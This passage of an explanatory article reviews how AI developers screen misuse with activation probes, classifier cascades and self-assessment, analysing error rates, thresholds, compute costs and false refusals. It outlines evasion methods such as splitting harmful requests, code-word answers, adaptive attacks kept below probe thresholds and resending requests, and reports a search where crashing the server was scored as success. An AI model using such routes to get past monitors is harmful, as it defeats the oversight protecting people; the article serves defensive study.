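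The MultiMax probes caught nearly all the long attacks but also produced many false positives. The 20-head version flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts, so it would be useless for anyone who works with large codebases. One likely reason is that its threshold was set on short prompts, where the maximum has far fewer chances to be high. The same applies to the linear probe that uses the highest moving average, the method from Anthropic's earlier study. That linear probe also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

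Rolling attention missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long ordinary prompts. The number of long attacks in the test is uncertain, because the researchers list 1,718 but also say they had to discard most of the original collection for overlapping with the training data, which left 436. The published percentages mostly fit a test set of about 231 attacks. If so, rolling attention missed 7 and plain attention missed 203, a difference too large to be explained by chance even with so few prompts.

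The comparison may slightly understate how well linear probes can perform. On a separate group of public datasets, the team's linear probe scored about 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a standard linear classifier from earlier work scored about 0.95. The team attributes the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. But poor training is unlikely to explain the failure on long prompts, because the mean linear probe missed only 14% of short attacks.

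Plain attention did as well as any other design on those public datasets, where the training and test data come from the same source. The benefit of rolling windows seems to come from the change in length between training and test inputs.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of escalating conversations, possibly because its training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks. It also missed many of the attacks rewritten as stories.

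### Do the best probes beat language models?

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error, at 2.04%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21%. The two leading rolling attention probes have errors of 2.50% and 2.64%, so they beat only Flash Lite among the three language models. Yet the researchers write in their results section that the rolling attention probe scored with MultiMax outperforms all the language models, and they say much the same in the caption to their opening figure. The contradiction remains in the fourth version of the paper. In their introduction, they describe the best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the table better.

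The stronger claim may be left over from an earlier draft, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. In the appendix results with that weighting, two rolling attention probes come first, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro. But the variant the researchers single out has an error of 0.95%, slightly higher than Pro's.

The published weighted errors also do not match the results of applying the stated weights to the published error rates. The main table's totals fit a weight of 2 on missed attacks rather than 5, and the appendix table's totals fit 0.4 rather than 1. With the stated weights, a language model would have the lowest weighted error in both tables. Flash would still lead the main table at about 3.1%, ahead of the two rolling attention probes at about 3.6% and 4.2%. Pro would lead the appendix table at about 1.4%, ahead of the best probe at about 1.6%.

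The probes also had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers tuned the probes' thresholds to the weighted error, while the language models answered a fixed prompt. The researchers tried eight other prompts, and none reduced both missed attacks and false positives.

The researchers warn that their error bars are wide and that most of them overlap, so these results don't show that Flash is clearly better. The error bars for the probes cover variation between training runs but not the limited size of the test sets, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

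The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, more than twice the rate for Flash, and it missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks. But it missed half as many long attacks, and it missed 2.41% of the requests altered with published jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash. The jailbreak result fits the argument that probes are harder to evade than text classifiers, but it depends heavily on the probe's design, since the mean linear probe missed 70% of the same requests. Because the selected probe and Flash fail on different inputs, the researchers also tested a system that passes uncertain cases from one to the other.

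### Random starts and an automated search

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a probe's training starts. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes with different seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on the validation prompts, which they also used to set thresholds. Compared with using the median seed, this reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 points for a typical design. The choice of design mattered much more. With the median seed, the selected design had an error of 2.7%, compared with 6.4% for the mean linear probe.

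Some seeds did much better on the test than the ones the team picked. For the AlphaEvolve design, the best seed had a test error of 1.7%, lower than Flash's, while the chosen seed had 2.5%. The validation data did not show which seed was better. More varied validation data might have helped, since its prompts were short and the test was meant to include unfamiliar conditions.

To compare designs fairly, the researchers repeatedly resampled the results of the 100 seeds and redid the selection each time. The selected probe beat plain attention in more than 99.6% of these resamples. It beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51%, which is no reason to prefer either one.

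AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the versions that score best on an automatic test are kept. The researchers gave it the code for a plain attention probe, and it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Early on, it independently produced a MultiMax probe with a learned weight for each head. The final design was more complicated and used both the highest and the lowest token scores.

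The researchers estimate that the search closed about half the gap between the starting probe and a perfect one. The improvement was smaller in the final comparison, where error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. They suspect that some of the apparent progress was noise, because the search also favored designs that got a good seed by chance. They reduced this effect by testing each design with several seeds.

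Kramár and colleagues present the result as evidence that a better-designed probe can handle long prompts after training only on short ones. The AlphaEvolve probe's weights were trained only on short prompts, but the search that produced its design used feedback from some long ones. It is therefore weaker evidence for the claim than the rolling attention probe, which people designed and which performs about as well.

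The search also needed supervision. Late in the run, comments about "Holographic Attention" began appearing in the programs, probably because one of the prompts had asked for crazy ideas. In a related experiment, the team used AlphaEvolve to improve an attacking model's prompts. Some of the resulting jailbreaks were long enough to crash the server, and the scoring counted the missing response as a success until the researchers fixed the scoring.

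### Attacks from unfamiliar sources

A probe can also fail on short prompts if they come from a source it has not seen in training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this failure in probes that detect high-stakes conversations, a different task from misuse screening. On data like their training data, the probes scored between 0.885 and 0.996. On a different collection of conversations, every probe's score fell by 0.20 to 0.28. The attention probe, which had scored highest, fell to 0.755, slightly below a simple mean probe at 0.774. McKenzie and colleagues had reported about 0.96 on the same unfamiliar data for an attention probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, so the problem may be smaller in larger models.

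A probe may do better on unfamiliar attacks if the model first gets an instruction to classify the message. David and Fomin (2026) tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate* on open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The system appends a short instruction to the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by labeling the message "malicious" or "benign". The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the extra text and lets the model answer the original message, so the reply to the user does not change.

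Tillman and Mossing had earlier found that such instructions help on GPT-4o. David and Fomin tested which part of the instruction matters and whether the benefit extends to new kinds of attack. They used 13 public benchmarks of jailbreaks, ordinary chats and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. They tested the probe on each benchmark after training it only on the others.

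They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of added text gained over none, averaged across the nine benchmarks that contain attacks:

| Text added after the user's message | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | 0.07 | 1.29 |
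| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| An instruction to classify as A or B | 3.61 | 1.18 | 2.71 |
| An instruction to classify as malicious or benign | 3.82 | 0.59 | 3.23 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin conclude that most of the gain comes from the classification format. The criterion still has some effect, because asking Llama to classify messages by grammar gained 2 points, while asking it to classify them by length lost 1.6. Naming the real classes also helped at a false positive rate of 1%, though the researchers caution that the measurement there is noisy.

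The effects varied widely between benchmarks. The malicious-or-benign instruction raised Llama's AUC from 80 to 90 on one benchmark and from 81 to 91 on another. The instruction to read carefully also helped on those two, but it reduced the AUC from 83 to 63 on a third. The malicious-or-benign instruction generally helped most where the probe had been weakest, partly because a probe that already scores 95 has little room to improve.

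The researchers found a possible reason for the gain on Gemma. Without the instruction, what distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones varied by benchmark, so a pattern learned from one benchmark often failed on another. The instruction raised the average AUC for such transfers from 0.74 to 0.93. This does not explain the result on Llama, which still gained almost 4 points even though its transfer score was already 0.93 without the instruction.

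Most of these tests used a linear probe that reads a single position. David and Fomin also tried probes that combine many positions, including attention and MultiMax designs. Adding text improved the AUC in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, probe and wording, with average gains between 0.4 and 4.5 points for the main layers. The best wording varied with the probe, so a developer would have to test several wordings. The method also adds little for a model like Qwen, where the classification instruction beat the instruction to read carefully on only four of the nine benchmarks.

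## From probe to decision: escalation to a second classifier

In Anthropic's production system, the probe's score determines which exchanges go to a second classifier and also contributes to the final decision. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built this version to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose a user asks Claude how a pesticide affects the nervous system. While Claude writes its answer, the probe computes a logit at every token and updates its running average. If the average stays below a threshold, the user simply gets the answer. If it rises above the threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

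$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the result is above a second threshold, the system blocks the exchange. The table shows three invented cases, with both thresholds set at zero for simplicity:

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final logit | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question about a pesticide | 2 | −4 | −0.7 | 0.33 | Answered |
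| Harmful answer in code words | 4 | −2 | 1.3 | 0.79 | Blocked |
| Harmful answer in plain language | 3 | 5 | 3.9 | 0.98 | Blocked |

The probe and the classifier disagree about the pesticide question and the answer in code words. On the pesticide question, the classifier's logit is much further from zero, so it determines the result. The probe's logit determines the result on the code words for the same reason. With a threshold of zero, the classifier can clear an exchange that the probe flagged only if its logit is at least 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as far below zero as the probe's is above it.

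A score's influence depends on its range as well as its weight. If the classifier's logits typically ranged from −10 to 10 and the probe's from −3 to 3, the classifier would usually determine the outcome despite its slightly smaller weight.

### Why the probe can afford many false alarms

Anthropic tested the system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a safeguard would flag without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000, and the system would refuse 500 of those and answer the rest as usual. If the system refused everything the probe escalated, it would refuse about 110 times as many. Anthropic compares escalation to referring a request to a manager instead of declining it.

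Setting the probe's threshold low also lets the system catch more of the harmful exchanges. McKenzie and colleagues found that their best probe for high-stakes conversations caught only 43% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. The probe caught substantially more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. They conclude that it could not be the only monitor where false alarms affect users directly, but could work as a first filter.

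An earlier Anthropic cascade used a small language model instead of a probe for the initial screening. Anthropic set the model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its red-teaming data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. OpenAI has also used a two-stage system, but its first classifier looks for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for attempts to get harmful help.

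A low threshold matters because harmful exchanges that the probe fails to escalate get no second check. The share of harmful exchanges that the system catches is

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{escalated}) \times P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{escalated})$$

If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the system then blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 93% overall. Even a perfect second classifier could not raise this above 98%.

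*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports such a loss in models that read images as well as text. The researchers ran a second check on inputs that a probe had flagged, and counted an input as unsafe only if the second check also flagged it. False positives fell to between 0% and 1.1%, but the combination caught fewer unsafe inputs than the probe alone. Anthropic's rule is less strict, because a high probe score can outweigh a mildly negative one from the classifier. The researchers also tried running the second check on inputs the probe had not flagged. This sent more than 90% of traffic to the second check and still performed worse than the better of the two checks alone.

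### Why the external classifier reads both sides

The first Constitutional Classifiers judged the user's input and the model's output separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found two weaknesses in this arrangement. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them together, so an input classifier may not recognise the request. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance with code words or metaphors. The answer then looks harmless to an output classifier, and some disguised answers can't be understood without the question.

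An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together. It first judges the prompt alone, then judges the exchange again after each new batch of answer tokens. The system stores the computations for text the classifier has already read, so it does not reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

This helps with split-up requests because the model often reassembles the pieces when it starts to answer, and the result tends to resemble ciphers in the classifier's training data. Code words are also easier to recognise next to the question that introduced them. The researchers gave whole exchanges to their existing input classifier and found that it worked well without a special training method. Human red-teamers found less than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query as with separate classifiers.

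These attacks also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers might therefore receive a wrong answer. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less, so the developer can't rely on this effect.

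### Evidence that the two make different errors

Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's helps only if they tend to fail on different exchanges. To check this, the researchers measured the Spearman rank correlation between pairs of classifiers on the roughly 7,000 red-teaming exchanges they had used to test the probe by itself. This correlation shows how similarly two classifiers rank the exchanges by how suspicious they seem, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

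The probe correlated less with the small external classifier than the extra-small external classifier did. All three learned from the same kind of data, so the probe's different ranking probably comes from reading activations instead of text, although it also uses a larger model's computations.

A low correlation doesn't show that combining two scores helps, since random scores would also have one. The number of attacks each combination stopped is better evidence. The researchers averaged the logits of each pair and set the thresholds as they had when testing the probe alone. The probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute to run.

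The researchers chose the mixing weight for each pair on the same exchanges they used to report the results, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. This tuning probably explains little of the probe's advantage, because the pair of external classifiers was tuned the same way and equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier. The attacks themselves may favour the probe, which is a bigger uncertainty. If the red-teamers wrote them to get past text classifiers, a probe would catch some that those classifiers miss.

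*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows that a probe's contribution can depend heavily on the attack. One probe, from the middle of a model, blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack, all of which scored well below the threshold. A probe from an earlier layer separated two collections of harmless text (AUC 0.866) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (AUC 0.643), so it was largely detecting topics. Such a probe might well disagree with a text classifier, but many of its disagreements would be useless.

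The cascade also benefits less from the differences between the probe and the external classifier than the test of averaged scores suggests, because in that test both scored every exchange. In the cascade, the probe can still help stop an attack that the classifier would have let through, but the classifier never scores the exchange if the attacker keeps the probe's score too low for escalation.

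### Google's rule with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe can also flag a prompt without a second check. It has a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and an upper threshold $\tau_2$. For a prompt with probe score $s$, the rule is

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

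With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a prompt that scores −4 goes through and one that scores 5 gets flagged. A prompt that scores 1 goes to a Gemini model, whose answer replaces the probe's. Google's rule doesn't average the two because the prompted Gemini model returns a yes or no instead of a logit. Under Anthropic's rule, the prompt scoring 5 would also go to the external classifier, which could still clear it. Google's rule saves that computation, but a harmless prompt that the probe scores above 3 stays flagged.

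The simplest way to set the thresholds is to put them at equal distances from the probe's usual decision threshold. The researchers did better by setting each one separately. Their method starts with Gemini judging every prompt, then gradually hands prompts over to the probe from both ends of the probe's ranking. Handing over the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts changes the total error by

$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\ell_i^{-} - \ell_i^{\text{LLM}}\right)$$

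Here $\ell_i^{-}$ is the loss from calling prompt $i$ harmless, and $\ell_i^{\text{LLM}}$ is the loss from using Gemini's verdict. A similar sum covers the highest-scoring prompts, which the probe calls harmful. The choices at the two ends do not affect each other, so the method can keep giving the probe more prompts from whichever end adds less error per Gemini call saved. The sum is negative when the probe's total loss on those prompts is lower than Gemini's, so a cascade can have a lower error than Gemini alone.

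To meet an exact compute budget, the system may have to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds. That would be risky for a misuse safeguard, because an attacker could resend a request until the system picked thresholds that let it through. The cascade with the lowest error has been shown not to need this random choice.

In one test, a cascade that used the selected rolling attention probe and deferred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. The error rose again when a cascade deferred more prompts than the best one did, which suggests that the probe's most confident verdicts were more reliable than Flash's on the same prompts. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level.

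The advantage over Flash is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap here too. According to an appendix, the same cascade defers about 3% of prompts, not 8%. The researchers also got these results by trying many thresholds on the test data. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter, but picking the lowest point on the resulting curve still favours the cascade.

The error bars themselves are rough. To calculate them, the researchers treat the cascade's error as a weighted average of the probe's 2.64% and Flash's 2.04%:

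$$0.92 \times 2.64\% + 0.08 \times 2.04\% \approx 2.59\%$$

This would make the cascade worse than Flash. The formula is accurate only if the deferred prompts are a random sample, but a cascade defers the prompts that the probe is most likely to get wrong. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a cascade can come close to Flash's accuracy while sending Flash a small share of prompts, but weak evidence that a cascade is more accurate than Flash.

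### An independent test

McKenzie and colleagues also tested cascades, using a probe on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They ranked all the conversations in a test by the probe's score, sent a fixed percentage from the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two models' scores for those conversations. They also tried sending the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring conversations, and using the larger of the two scores or the language model's score alone, but sending the middle and averaging worked most consistently.

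Most of these cascades did better than either the probe or the language model alone, even when the language model was a small fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B that was less accurate than the probe. A weaker model can improve the result only if some of its errors are different, so this supports Anthropic's finding with other models and another task. But adding a Gemma 3 1B that was prompted rather than fine-tuned made the results much worse, and no cascade beat the strongest language model, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. A cascade with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B matched that model's accuracy while sending it only 40% of the conversations.

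McKenzie's team would not recommend choosing conversations from the middle of the ranking in a deployed system, where a high-stakes score would be used to flag a conversation for further processing. The method also suits misuse screening poorly, because almost all real traffic is harmless and the middle of the ranking consists of ordinary conversations. It was a sensible place to look for uncertain cases in the team's tests because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. Anthropic's rule avoids this problem by escalating the highest scores, and Google's does so by defining its middle range with fixed scores instead of ranks.

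*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) raises three other objections to the McKenzie design. First, the system needs a whole batch of conversations before it can rank them, so it can't act on each one as it arrives. Second, it always sends the same number to the language model, however many need checking. Neither of these objections applies to fixed thresholds. Third, a probe's uncertainty doesn't show whether the language model would do any better, since some cases are hard for both.

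That objection partly applies to Google's cascade too. Its thresholds reflect how often Gemini corrects the probe, but the rule still treats all prompts with the same score alike. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* proposes a cascade with a statistical guarantee on either the share of inputs it delegates or its safety performance.

### What can follow a flag

The system can refuse to answer if it flags the prompt before the model has written anything, or stop the response if it flags the exchange partway through an answer. In Anthropic's design, one flag blocks all further output, but the user keeps any text already displayed.

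A developer can also pass the conversation to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Users with harmless requests still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and attackers get help only from a model with less knowledge.

The mildest option is to deliver the answer and review the exchange offline. The review comes too late to withhold the answer, but it allows slower checks by a larger model or a person, and a false alarm does not interrupt the user. A developer who uses flags only for review can therefore set a lower final threshold than one who uses them to refuse, as long as the reviewers can handle the number of flagged exchanges.

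## What screening costs

The external classifier uses nearly all the compute in a probe-based cascade, even though it reads only a small share of the traffic. The probe uses so little that a developer can run it on every token without a noticeable increase in compute. Because Anthropic does not disclose the sizes of its own models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the gap between probe and classifier with two of Google's open models.

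### Operations per token

The probe in their example guards Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. They take it to have 46 layers, each of which produces a list of 4,096 activations for every token. A probe that reads all the layers does one multiplication and one addition for each activation. With $L$ layers and lists of length $d$, this takes

$$2Ld = 2 \times 46 \times 4096 \approx 377{,}000$$

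operations per token. The external classifier in the example is Gemma 3 4B. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so this one needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many as the probe.

The conclusion does not depend on the exact layer count or width. If both were doubled, the probe would need about 1.5 million operations per token, and the classifier would still need more than 5,000 times as many.

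By the same rule, the guarded model needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe would add about 0.0007% to the computation of running it and the classifier about 15%. The rule leaves out the part of a language model's computation that grows with the length of the text. The probe has no such part, so its advantage over the classifier is larger in long conversations.

### Where the savings come from

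The cost of a cascade is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of running the first stage on all traffic, $c_2$ is the cost of running the second stage on all traffic, and $f$ is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this formula in their 2025 study. They counted only harmless inputs in $f$, on the assumption that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic.

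Anthropic's earlier cascade used a small language model as its first stage, at about a third of the cost of the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1, the total is

$$0.333 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.433$$

The first stage accounts for 77% of this computation, which matches the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. That system therefore used most of its computation for initial checks of ordinary conversations.

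With a probe as the first stage, $c_1$ is close to zero. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055. Dividing 0.433 by 0.055 gives 7.9, close to the eightfold saving in the paper. If the probe had escalated 10% of traffic, as the model it replaced did, the saving would have been 4.3-fold. The lower escalation rate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The calculation assumes that escalated exchanges are about as long as the rest. If they were twice as long on average, the second stage would use twice as much compute.

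The researchers compare four systems on a scale where their rebuilt version of the first Constitutional Classifiers costs 100:

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade that starts with a small language model | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

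The drop from 150 to 3.5 is the fortyfold saving that Anthropic emphasises, but probes are responsible for only part of it. The exchange classifier in the second row is a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, while both cascades use a newer classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, along with more efficient software. The table implies what that newer classifier would cost if it read everything:

$$\frac{27.8}{0.433} \approx \frac{3.5}{0.055} \approx 64$$

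The newer classifier alone would cut the cost from 150 to about 64, a factor of 2.3. Running it on only 5.5% of traffic cuts it by a further factor of 18. The researchers credit the updated classifier with a threefold saving, which does not quite match their other figures. If the threefold figure is right, the cascade contributes a factor of about 14 rather than 18.

### What the headline ratios compare

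Anthropic and Google have published several impressive ratios, but these have different baselines:

| Reported figure | System | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times cheaper | Anthropic's production cascade | Older exchange classifier on all traffic |
| 8 times cheaper | Anthropic's production cascade | Cascade without a probe |
| 100 times cheaper | Anthropic's experimental cascade, on test data | Newer small classifier on all traffic |
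| About 1% extra | Anthropic's production cascade | Claude Opus 4 without classifiers |
| Over 10,000 times cheaper | Google's probe alone | Prompted Gemini models |
| One-fiftieth of the cost | Google's probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flash on every prompt |

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the hundredfold saving on the same red-teaming exchanges they used to test the probe by itself. They varied the probe's threshold and found a setting at which the cascade stopped more attacks than the small classifier did alone, with a hundredth of the compute. Since the second stage uses almost all the compute, the probe would be sending it about 1% of the work at that setting. In production, the probe escalates 5.5%, so the saving against the same baseline is about 18-fold. Anthropic may have chosen a lower threshold to be safe, or real traffic may trigger the probe more often.

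The 1% figure is the most useful for a company deciding whether it can afford the safeguard, because it compares the system with the cost of running the model. It roughly agrees with the other figures, since the first Constitutional Classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. But Anthropic's 1% figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, whereas the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The percentage would be higher on any model cheaper to run, because the external classifier would cost the same.

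Google's 10,000-fold figure compares the cost of a probe alone, without the second stage, with that of Gemini models that read every prompt. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor about as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of serving that model. If so, a probe at one ten-thousandth of the monitor's cost would add about 0.01%, and a cascade at one-fiftieth would add about 2%. By this rough conversion, Google's cascade has about twice the overhead of Anthropic's, though both are small.

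The one-fiftieth figure is hard to reconcile with the share of prompts that Google's cascade defers to Flash. The cascade should cost about a twelfth as much as Flash if it defers 8% of prompts, as the main text says, or about a thirty-third as much if it defers 3%, as an appendix says. The figure could still be right if the deferred prompts are shorter than average, which is possible in a test that includes prompts of almost a million tokens. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, makes Pro look cheaper than it is, because the team didn't count the hidden reasoning that Pro generates before it answers.

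### False refusals

A safeguard also burdens the people it wrongly refuses. In the shadow deployment, Anthropic's production system would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper also includes any harmful queries the system would have refused. The rate of false refusals is therefore somewhat lower, by an unknown amount.

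The summary also describes an 87% drop from the first Constitutional Classifiers, but their published figure of 0.38% was an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, not a refusal rate. The rebuilt version is a better comparison because the researchers calibrated it the same way as the exchange classifier. It refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's rate is about a third lower.

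The new system refuses 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.036% for the cascade without a probe, which is an extra 140 refusals per million. This increase may be a trade-off for the eightfold saving in computation, since the probe flags more harmless science than the external classifiers do and its score counts towards the final decision. But the two systems guarded different models, which may also explain some of the difference.

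An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is about biology or chemistry research, and all the refusals fall on those conversations. With an overall refusal rate of 0.05%, researchers would have 5% of those conversations refused. Developers sometimes accept such a burden deliberately, as Anthropic did with the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

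### Costs that the ratios leave out

The ratios cover only the computation done while the model is in use. Training a probe on short texts adds little computation, but training on long ones can add a lot. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data, training took 22 times as much computation.

The team's training method goes over the same activations 1,000 times, so it is fastest when all of them fit in the accelerator chips' memory. A single prompt can contain a million tokens. At 4,096 activations per token, as in the Gemma example, and two bytes per activation, one layer's activations for such a prompt take up about 8 gigabytes, and a probe that reads 46 layers would need about 377 gigabytes. The activations for a whole collection of long prompts did not fit, even on a large cluster, so the team had to keep moving data between the chips and the host computers.

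A 22-fold increase may be tolerable for one probe, but it adds up when a team tries many designs. The automated search with AlphaEvolve tested about 2,500, and the researchers say training on long prompts would have required much more compute. This is a large part of the appeal of a design that can be trained on short prompts and still works on long ones.

A developer also has to train a new probe for each new model, because each weight in a probe belongs to a particular activation in a particular layer, and another model's activations do not line up with it. Anthropic's tests used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, for example, while the production probe runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An external classifier reads text, so it can guard several models. After each change of model, the developer would also need to set the thresholds again, check the weights in the combined score and repeat the red-teaming,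 which together take more work than training the probe.

Probes also take engineering work, because the software that serves the model has to pass activations to the probe at every token without slowing the answer down. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people for adding probes to Gemini's production systems, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues list 14 who worked on the infrastructure for their probes and classifiers. A company that uses someone else's model through an online interface normally receives only text, so it cannot add a probe.

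Probes have an advantage in speed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a probe can score an answer while the model generates it, whereas a separate classifier lags by at least one step. A cascade delays only the small share of inputs it sends to the second stage.

### Retraining the last layer

Besides probes, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried reusing the guarded model's computation by copying its final layer and retraining the copy as a classifier. The prompt passes through the shared layers once. The original final layer then produces the answer, and the copy completes a short added text with "harmful" or "not". They preferred this to training the guarded model itself to detect misuse, which could affect its other abilities and make the safeguard harder to update.

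The classifiers' training set contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test included about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous biology questions and 2,500 prompts from red-teamers. All the classifiers read only the user's prompt, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the text a model processes.

The retrained layer did about as well as a separate classifier that would use 25% of the guarded model's computation. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. Compared with fully trained models that had the same test results, the partly retrained models did worse on data like their training data, so their strength was in handling unfamiliar attacks. The researchers attribute this strength to the larger underlying model.

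The study gives these costs, as a share of the cost of running the guarded model:

| Method | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe that reads the end of an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
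| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The cost figures are assumptions, because the true ones would reveal details of Anthropic's models. The third method adds a question about whether the prompt is harmful and reads the activations at the end of that question, so the guarded model must process extra text before answering.

The researchers then used each method as the first stage of a cascade, with a fully retrained copy of the largest model as the second stage. Both the retrained layer and the moving-average probe reduced compute more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. The retrained layer generally did better, but the probe did better when the total had to stay below 5% of the largest model's compute, because it left more for the second stage. If the second stage uses as much compute as the guarded model and the limit is 5%,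 a probe that uses 0.1% leaves enough to escalate 4.9% of inputs. The retrained layer uses 4.25%, which leaves enough for only 0.75%.

In some settings, a cascade was also slightly more accurate than its second stage alone, even though the two scores were not averaged. The first stage cleared some harmless prompts that the larger classifier would have flagged, and it missed few harmful ones. The researchers warn that this gain may not hold against attackers who learn to get past the first stage.

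These results were a reasonable argument for the retrained layer in 2025, since that study's probes were clearly weaker. The newer probe narrowed the accuracy gap with hardly any extra computation. Anthropic's whole production cascade now adds about 1% to the computation on Claude Opus 4, less than the overhead assumed for the retrained layer alone.

### Letting Claude assess its own conversations

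Anthropic has also begun using the guarded model itself as the classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then writes a brief assessment that the user does not see. It records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, whether Claude refused, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and a one-sentence reason.

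Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. While it generates an answer, a model stores intermediate results for all the earlier text in the KV cache, so it does not have to process that text again for every new token. Claude therefore only has to process the instruction and generate a few more tokens.

Each self-assessment takes about ten extra tokens, and the checks increase total computation by less than 2%, according to the Bengali newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*. Ten tokens leave little room for a written reason, so this is probably the length of a typical assessment that finds nothing wrong. The newspaper compares the increase with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards and up to 16% for OpenAI's, but the 24% matches the first Constitutional Classifiers. Self-assessment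 doesn't clearly use less computation than the probe cascade, which adds 1%, but it checks for many more kinds of misuse.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a language model prompted to look for misuse. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that this classifier judged potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. The comparison treats the classifier's judgments as correct, so harmful conversations that the classifier misses do not count against self-assessment.

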